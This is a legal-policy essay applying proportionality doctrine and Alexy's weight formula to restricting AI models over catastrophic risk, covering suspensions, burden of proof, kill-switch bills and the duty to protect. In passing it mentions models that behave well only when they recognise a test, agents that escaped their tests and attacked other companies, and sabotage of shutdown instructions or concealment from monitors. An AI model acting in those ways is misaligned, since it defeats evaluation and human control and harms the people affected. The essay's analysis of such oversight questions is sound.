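Q = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right that the measure limits, and the bottom line describes the interest that it protects. I is the burden on the right in the top line, and the harm to the interest if the authority does nothing in the bottom line. A is the general importance of the right or interest, and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions. I is 1 if the burden or harm is light, 2 if it is moderate and 4 if it is serious. R is 1 if the assumptions are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. If the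 right and the interest have the same general importance, A cancels out.

Borowski explains in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that if the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate, while if it is below 1, the measure stands. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which the usual definition of proportionality resolves in the government's favor. The German rule that cigarette packets must carry health warnings is an easy case. The result is 1/4 because the burden on tobacco companies is light and the harm from smoking is serious and certain.

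Now suppose that an authority restricts an AI model that might help somebody start a pandemic. The burden on the provider is moderate and certain. The harm is serious, but the evidence for it is in the weakest class:

Q = (2 × 1) / (4 × 1/4) = 2

The restriction fails. But suppose that the best available estimate is a one in 10,000 chance of 10 million deaths, and that the restriction would remove it. That is 1,000 expected deaths, and hardly anyone would think that a moderate burden on one company outweighs them. Changing one input at a time shows where the result comes from:

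| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / (4 × 1/4) | 2, fails |
| The evidence is certain | 2 / (4 × 1) | 1/2, passes |
| The worst harms score 16, not 4 | 2 / (16 × 1/4) | 1/2, passes |
| 8 billion people would die | 2 / (4 × 1/4) | 2, fails |
| One person would die | 2 / (4 × 1/4) | 2, fails |

The restriction fails only because the scale's top value and the discount for weak evidence act together. Weak evidence removes three quarters of the harm's weight, and because the scale ends at 4, the number of deaths cannot make up for it. The last two rows give the same result although one harm is eight billion times as large as the other.

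The formula can also produce the opposite error. If the burden on the provider were light, the result would be 1 and the authority could act. It could equally act against a one in 10,000 chance of a single death, which is 0.0001 expected deaths. Discounting this risk by only three quarters gives it much more weight than its probability warrants. The formula ignores most of the difference in both probability and scale, and these two omissions cancel out only by luck.

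One good reply on Alexy's behalf is that reliability is not the same as probability. If engineers have carefully measured a risk of one in 10,000, the evidence for that risk is certain, and the restriction passes as in the second row of the table. This reply works for worn-out cranes and perhaps for reactors, but the estimate for an AI catastrophe is itself weak, so the discount still applies.

A second reply is that the scale can be longer. Alexy describes a nine-step scale that doubles from 1 to 256, and says that the number of steps has no fixed upper limit. A burden in the middle scores 16 and the gravest harm 256. Even if the evidence is the weakest possible, which reduces the 256 to 64, the result is 16 / 64, or 1/4, and the restriction passes. But if the authority wanted to recall the provider's only model, the burden might score 128, and the result would be 2 again. Ten million deaths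 are a million times worse than ten deaths, but the scale covers a factor of only 256. Alexy also doubts that lawyers could use a scale much finer than nine steps, since nobody understands what a "seriously slightly moderate" burden would be.

Giving human life a higher general importance than business freedom also helps. If life scores 4 and business freedom 1, the result in the pandemic example falls to 1/2. But the added weight is the same for one life as for ten million. Borowski notes that the formula can add up several protected interests. A disaster that threatened health, property and the environment would then weigh more than one that threatened health alone, but the formula would still be adding kinds of interest rather than people.

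The most important reply is that judges do not use the formula. Alexy says that the numbers only illustrate judgements that lawyers make in words. *Una vez más*, a paper on a rival version, criticises the formula for misstating the rules behind it, which only limit an authority's discretion. On that view, a bad result is a fault in the formula, not in the law it models. The German courts' sliding scale, which requires a lower probability as the harm grows, would indeed treat the pandemic example differently.

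This defence of the doctrine is fair but partial. A judge makes the same mistake without any arithmetic by calling the harm "serious", the evidence "speculative" and the burden "considerable". The AI Act does not prevent this either. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity without saying how to combine them, and that the Commission has not presented a method. They read the Act as putting severity first, partly because an expected value on its own can make a very severe but improbable harm look small.

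The discount also gives companies a reason to keep the evidence weak. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", where a provider that assesses its own system chooses a method that makes the risk look low. In the pandemic example, the order fails when the evidence is in the weakest class. If the provider's tests raised the evidence to the middle class, the result would be a stalemate, which the authority wins. The provider therefore has a strong reason not to run those tests unless the law requires them.

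### Is the doctrine or the authority at fault?

An authority can under-react because the law stops it or because it doesn't use the powers it has. To tell these apart, we can ask whether a court would have upheld the order that nobody made. If so, the authority is at fault, but if the order would have failed even though the expected harm clearly outweighed the burden of the order, the doctrine is at fault. Five other possible causes look rather different under this check.

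**The bar on hypothetical risk.** The test gives no weight to a warning below the threshold in *Pfizer*, however many people would die if the warning were true. An order based on such a warning would fail, so the limit is part of the doctrine itself. It matters most for dangers that tests can't yet reveal, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Defenders of the threshold can reply that it is low, that it keeps out invented disasters, and that an authority that can't yet meet it can still demand documents and look for evidence. The threshold also explains none of the delays in the AI cases, because the harm from Grok's images, Cruise's accident and the attack by OpenAI's agents had already occurred.

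**An authority may wrongly assume that a milder measure works equally well.** The doctrine protects safety here, because an authority need not choose a filter that may work less well. The mistake is to treat "nearly as well" as "equally well". Mougan and colleagues accept that a regulator may treat two safety evaluations as equally effective if the difference between them is negligible for the risk in question. That is sensible for most risks. In the pandemic example, though, a filter that removes 99% of the danger leaves ten expected deaths, and a hundred test runs could easily fail to distinguish it from a perfect one.

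Choosing the filter might still be right, because a full suspension may do too much harm to be justified by the last 1%. But this should be decided at the balancing step, where somebody has to state that the filter leaves ten expected deaths and defend the choice. If the authority declares the two measures equal at the necessity step, its reasoning leaves out the ten deaths. The fault then lies with whoever applied the test, since the doctrine requires them to compare the measures rather than assume they are equal.

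**A proportionality test can react too little when an authority judges each decision alone.** Suppose that AI companies release 1,000 new models and updates, each with a one in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million people. An authority that looks at one release at a time sees a tiny probability each time and allows all 1,000. Together, the releases carry about a 1% chance of at least one disaster, and the expected number of deaths is about 100,000.

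The best answer to this worry is that the authority doesn't need to add up the risks if it weighs each decision properly. Every release adds about 100 expected deaths, and if the benefits of each release justify that risk, the benefits of all of them justify the total. Accumulation does damage only when the authority treats each small risk as zero, and so counts the total as zero too. The doctrine is partly at fault, because the German idea of residual risk comes close to allowing this, and the English judges in *Bridges* did something similar when they refused to add up small effects on many people. A legislature can correct for this by acting on the total, as the German parliament did when it closed all the country's reactors, but an agency deciding about one model usually can't.

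Authorities tend to wait for an incident before they act. Aviation authorities have some of the strongest powers to stop a product, yet the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 only after its flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. Proportionality does not require authorities to wait for harm. EU product law takes potential harm into account, and the Council won in *Pfizer* without identifying any patient who had been harmed.

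Some statutes require authorities to wait for an incident. According to Perez, Vietnam's AI law generally lets agencies suspend a system only after a serious incident, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would give the government a similar power. An accident is better evidence than a laboratory test, and if the harm is small and reversible, authorities can learn from a few accidents without much damage. The risk that a robotaxi might get stuck in wet concrete, for example, was no reason to ban robotaxis. The argument for waiting fails where the first accident could be catastrophic, or where a minor incident is unlikely to come first. Most of the blame for waiting in those cases belongs to authorities and to the legislators who made an incident a condition for acting.

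**Legal challenges will probably come from providers.** A provider knows when an order has harmed it, and it can afford lawyers. The people a future disaster would kill don't know that they would be its victims. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account, as Perez notes. Officials may therefore have to defend a restriction in court, but probably not a decision to do nothing. Even if the test is neutral, this will push a cautious authority towards doing too little.

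Victims have more legal recourse than this suggests. Dutch organisations won against both SyRI and Grok by suing in the general interest. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights let an association of older Swiss women sue over their country's climate policy and ruled in its favour, though it turned away the individual women who had joined the case. These claimants could rely on harm that was already under way or that scientists had documented for decades, which the woman who sued over CERN's collider could not do. Providers also sue less often than one might expect. OpenAI, for example, chose to negotiate in Italy. There is still an imbalance, but it comes from the rules on who may go to court and the vagueness of the duty to protect, not from the four steps.

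### How much the test already allows

The court cases give little evidence that proportionality stops authorities from acting. Courts upheld the bans on hormones, virginiamycin and bacitracin, and the restrictions on insecticides that harm bees. They also upheld the closure of Germany's reactors, which was decided with almost no new evidence about those reactors. Several of the authorities that lost had skipped a step that takes little effort, such as holding a proper hearing at Biblis or assessing the costs of restricting fipronil. An authority can avoid most of these defeats with a week of preparation.

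These victories are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come only from orders that authorities were willing to make. If officials drop every order they expect to lose, they will win most of the rest, and nobody will see what the test prevented. Still, Grok's case suggests that the law was not the obstacle. The Commission could very probably have restricted the editing function on X under the existing test but did not try, so a looser test would not have helped the people in the pictures.

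Authorities also go too far. Three rows of the table show measures that look excessive, and three show measures that look too weak or too late, so the cases show no consistent bias in either direction. The two kinds of mistake are not equally serious, however, because an authority can lift a suspension but nobody can recall the images that Grok's users have copied. This is a good reason to prefer a short suspension when in doubt. But some suspensions would themselves put people in danger, for instance by sending Waymo's passengers back to human drivers or by taking Mythos 5 away from people who repair software flaws, so a rule that always favoured stopping the system would sometimes cause deaths.

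The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long attacked strong versions of the precautionary principle, but in an essay published by the Cato Institute he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. He compares this to buying insurance. The dispute between critics and supporters of precaution is therefore more about how good the evidence for a low probability has to be than about whether a low probability can ever justify an order.

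This leaves two faults in the doctrine itself. It gives no weight to risks below some threshold, whether they are classed as hypothetical or residual. Above the threshold, it encourages judges to sort harms into a few rough classes, so ten deaths and ten million can end up in the same class. Both faults matter only where the feared harm is enormous and the evidence for it is thin. The delays people have actually suffered, as with Grok, came mostly from authorities that had the evidence and the power to act but did not.

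Of the ten cases in the table, only the collider case combined an enormous feared harm with very thin evidence, and the court was almost certainly right to let the experiment run. An AI catastrophe would be a harder case. Agents have escaped from their tests and attacked other companies, so the evidence is already better than anything the complainant in Karlsruhe could offer, but it is much weaker than the evidence that a reactor core can melt. No European court has yet had to decide a case where the evidence falls between those two.

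## Ways to correct the test for rare catastrophes

In the pandemic example, Alexy's weight formula rejected a restriction that would remove a one in 10,000 chance of 10 million deaths, because (2 × 1) / (4 × 1/4) is 2. Five corrections would change that result:

| Correction | What changes in the example | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale of probability | Weak evidence counts as 1/2 because the harm is so grave | 1, a tie |
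| Harm scale without a top value | Ten million deaths score 256 | 1/32, passes |
| Short renewable suspension | The burden falls to 1 | 1, a tie |
| Burden of proof on the provider | The danger counts as certain until the provider rebuts it | 1/2, passes |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | The legislature does the weighing beforehand | None in the single case |

A tie leaves the choice to the authority.

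### Lower thresholds and longer scales

The proportional sliding scale from the crane and reactor comparison sets the probability threshold for 10 million deaths at one in a billion. The estimate in the pandemic example is 100,000 times higher, so the restriction would be justified even if the estimate were far too high. The best argument for the sliding scale is that a rough estimate is good enough when it is far from the threshold.

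Nobody can show that a risk is smaller than one in a billion, so if the required quality of evidence may fall along with the required probability, almost any coherent story about a disaster justifies an order. The scale should therefore lower only the required probability, and the authority should still need what *Pfizer* required, a plausible mechanism that scientists have partly confirmed. This rule keeps out invented disasters, but it also keeps out real dangers that no test can yet reveal, and no version of the scale avoids both errors.

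A longer harm scale corrects the other half of the formula. Suppose ten deaths score 4, and the score doubles with each tenfold increase in deaths. Ten million deaths then score 256, and the restriction passes easily. But the death of everyone on Earth would score about 1,900. Even after the discount for the weakest evidence, that outweighs 256, the heaviest burden on Alexy's nine-step scale. A poorly supported warning of human extinction would therefore justify any measure.

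To prevent this, the evidence scale has to be open at the bottom as well. If the harm score rises in proportion to the number of deaths, and the authority multiplies it by the actual probability, the formula distinguishes a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk. But it is then an ordinary expected-value calculation, and judges would need a source for the probability.

Lawyers may also object to counting lives. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save other people. That objection is weak here because restricting an AI model normally costs a company money and doesn't sacrifice anyone.

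### Suspensions that expire

A two-week suspension is usually a light burden, which brings the quotient down to 1. The authority can use the two weeks for testing. If the tests raise the evidence from the weakest class to the middle one, even a moderate burden produces a tie. If they are reassuring, the authority lifts the suspension. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues similarly that if AI systems one day have rights, proportionality might not permit deleting a system over a merely predicted risk, but would readily permit a temporary suspension if that was enough to prevent extreme harm. The argument is probably stronger for a provider's business freedom, which courts protect less than life or liberty.

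The problem with short suspensions is that they can be renewed. Ten consecutive two-week suspensions last twenty weeks, but an authority that weighs each one separately will find a light burden every time. This is the same mistake as approving 1,000 slightly risky models one by one. The authority should therefore count the burden from the first day of the first suspension. After a few renewals, the burden will then score 2, and the suspension will fail the test unless the evidence has improved. Perez proposes emergency orders that expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also have to state the conditions for resuming deployment and who may certify that the provider has met them.

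Some suspensions impose a heavy burden from the start, for example if a start-up has only one product or a hospital relies on the model. A two-week suspension also achieves little if the authority has nobody who can run the tests.

### Making the provider prove safety

The law could instead presume that every model above a set level of capability is dangerous until its provider shows otherwise. The danger then counts as certain, and the restriction passes with a quotient of 1/2. The provider also no longer has a reason to avoid tests, because it needs them to rebut the presumption. Makers of medicines and pesticides already have to supply evidence of safety before they can sell their products.

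However, the provider may be unable to prove what the law requires. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, and in the example a risk of that size still means 1,000 expected deaths. If the law required proof that no catastrophe was possible, the presumption would amount to a ban. A more reasonable law would require things a provider can show, such as that independent testers attacked the safeguards for a month without success and that the provider can shut the model down within minutes. A provider that met these requirements would rebut the presumption, and the authority would again need its own evidence.

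Deciding which models the presumption should cover is also hard. Legislators tend to use training computation as a proxy for capability. Anthropic (2026) suggests in its June 2026 policy framework covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company concedes that dangerous models may need less computation in future, and its proposal would not cover a small firm with such a model. A threshold based on capability would cover that firm, but somebody would have to test the model first to know whether the threshold applied. A cheap screening test for every new model could solve most of this problem.

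### Danger on both sides

All these corrections make it easier to stop a system, so Cass Sunstein's objection applies to them. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction, because both carry risks. A regulator that demands more years of testing for a new drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients die while they wait for the drug. Sunstein says people think the principle gives them an answer only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

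Suppose the model in the pandemic example also helps laboratories detect outbreaks, and restricting it adds a one in 10,000 chance that they miss a natural pandemic that kills 10 million people. Restricting the model and leaving it unrestricted now each carry 1,000 expected deaths. A sliding scale or a longer harm scale applies equally to both dangers, so neither helps the authority decide. The authority has to compare the evidence for the two dangers and look for a measure that reduces one without increasing the other, such as restricting the model for everyone except the laboratories.

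Sunstein accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. If some possible outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can say how probable they are, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that the authority should consider the precaution's burdens, prefer the least burdensome one that works, and check that it does not create a catastrophic risk of its own. A short suspension of one dangerous function would often satisfy this rule. The order that took Mythos 5 away from people who repair software flaws is a harder case, because a large cyberattack was the worst outcome with or without the order.

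Sunstein's rule depends on the probability being unknown, and people disagree about when that condition is met. If one in 10,000 is a meaningful estimate, even a rough one, the authority should use it rather than look only at the worst outcome. If it is just a guess, the rule is more attractive, but it gives the authority no way to tell a remote danger from a moderately likely one.

### Triggers written in advance

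The last correction in the table lets legislators do the weighing in advance. A statute could provide, for example, that if independent testers get past a safeguard against biological weapons, the provider must switch off the affected function within a day. The authority then checks only whether the trigger has occurred. A court could still review the statute itself, but legislators usually have more freedom than an agency, as the German reactor cases showed. But lawmakers have to guess years ahead which signs will matter, and a badly chosen trigger stays in force until they amend the statute.

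Two American proposals, neither of which is law, contain triggers of this kind:

| | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | An incident that has already happened |
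| Causes covered | Biological weapons, escape from the developer's control, cyberattacks | Unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control |
| Pandemic example | Probably no order | No order until an incident |

Anthropic had been circulating its draft bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The draft sets a threshold of 50 casualties and requires the risk to be "imminent" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Ten million deaths would be 200,000 times that threshold, but a court could easily find that a one in 10,000 chance of them is not "imminent". A probable cyberattack that would seriously injure 60 people would qualify. The draft therefore leaves out the sliding scale and handles the largest risks worst. Anthropic's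 June framework defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", which would fit the pandemic example much better.

Critics object mainly to the procedure. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model causes to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In terms of Alexy's fraction, the draft specifies the numerator but omits the denominator. Calvin's criticism is a little unfair, because the court would already have found a large and imminent risk before weighing these harms, but adding a sentence that tells the court to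 consider both sides would remove the doubt.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it when needed. He also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds, which come from California law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue later, because some mistakes with advanced AI are permanent. He notes that American workplace safety law, one of the precedents Cimino cited, lets the government obtain a temporary order without notifying the company.

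After the Fable 5 order, companies have good cause to fear officials who act without explanation, but a full court case is too slow for an emergency. An agency order that expires after a few days unless a court extends it would largely address both concerns.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill two members of the U.S. House introduced in July, is much faster. The secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, from suspending some accounts to shutting the system down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime and could owe up to $20 million for each day it did not. If the secretary failed to answer within five days, the request would count as rejected. The bill sets no end date for an order.

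Its trigger is better than one that only counts casualties, because it includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction even if nobody is hurt. But the incident must occur outside "structured testing", so the secretary could not act on laboratory results, however alarming, even though they may be the only warning of a rare catastrophe. The exclusion also makes the attack on Hugging Face a borderline case. OpenAI could say that its agents were taking part in a test, and the government could answer that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet.

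### Perez's two layers

A trigger for suspending or restricting an AI system is useless if nobody can carry out the decision. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to other services, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and stopping an agent at one may leave it running at another. None of the forty legal and policy documents he surveyed covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

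The first layer of Perez's reform is meant to ensure that an agent can be stopped. Companies would have to maintain the means to stop it at each place they control. In an emergency, an authority could order data centres and model-hosting services to interrupt a particular activity, while limiting disruption to other users. Perez also discusses processors that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. With these, a system would stop if nobody acted, whereas normally it would keep running. But whoever controlled the renewals, or stole the codes, would have great power over other people's computing.

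The second layer is designed for cases where a stop fails. Hospitals, banks and utilities would need to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. Some actions, such as large transfers or deletions, would take effect only after a delay, and institutions would keep copies of essential records where no AI agent could reach them.

These safeguards also make a suspension easier to justify. If a hospital can still treat patients while the model is off, the burden of the suspension may fall from moderate to light, which turns the quotient of 2 into a tie. The safeguards are a more reliable improvement than changing the formula because they reduce the harm a mistaken order does, but every hospital and bank would have to pay for a backup it might never need. Perez's emergency orders also require "serious, imminent harm", so an authority that read "imminent" strictly would have the same difficulty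 with the pandemic example as a court under Anthropic's draft.

Another of his proposals deals with authorities that do nothing. If a business that uses an AI system submits credible evidence that a condition for stopping it may have been met, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. If the authority refused to act, the business would at least know why.

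### A minimum level of action

The five corrections mostly widen what an authority may do. Its obligations come from the duty to protect, which the European Court of Human Rights has developed largely in cases about disasters that officials had been warned about.

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that buried nearby slum dwellings and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger almost two years earlier. The court held that Turkey had violated the right to life because officials knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living there. A gas-extraction system could have prevented the explosion without excessive public spending. *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned mudslides that hit the town of Tyrnauz in 2000. A state institute had repeatedly asked for repairs to a damaged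 protective dam and for observation posts to warn residents, but the authorities had provided neither. The court ruled against Russia, although it gives states more latitude over natural disasters than over dangerous human activities.

The duty has two parts. A state must have laws for licensing, operating and supervising dangerous activities, even when it expects no particular accident. It must also take practical measures against a particular danger, but only once it knows, or should know, of a real and immediate risk. The court does not require these measures to involve an impossible or disproportionate effort.

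The court has since relaxed what "immediate" means. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), it said the threat to life must be serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and somewhat close to the harm in time and substance. Deciding the case under the right to private life, it found that Switzerland had failed to set adequate limits on its greenhouse gas emissions and had missed its earlier targets. States have little discretion over whether to pursue such targets but a lot over how to pursue them. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), which concerned decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples, the court held that uncertainty about the exact effects on each resident's health did not release the state from its duty.

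German constitutional law has a similar minimum for state action, the ban on insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*), alongside the maximum set by proportionality. In its 1993 abortion judgment, the Constitutional Court required protection to be appropriate, effective and based on careful investigation of the facts. In practice, the court finds a breach only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of the aim. Its 2021 climate decision found no breach of the duty to protect, even though it struck down part of the Climate Protection Act. The court relied instead on the freedom of people who would face drastic emissions cuts after 2030.

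Under these cases, a general warning that advanced AI might kill everyone would hardly oblige a government to suspend a particular model, though it might oblige the government to have rules and a competent supervisor. The duty becomes more specific as the evidence does. If an authority had test results showing that a particular model helped novices make a dangerous pathogen despite its safeguards, doing nothing would be very hard to defend, but a court would probably let the authority choose between restricting the model and suspending it.

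The pandemic example, with weak evidence and a one in 10,000 chance, probably falls below that level. A court could still reasonably expect the authority to investigate, because demanding documents and testing the model are small burdens compared with 1,000 expected deaths. But no European court has applied the duty to an AI catastrophe, and judges decided how much warning had been enough at Istanbul and Tyrnauz only after the disasters had happened.
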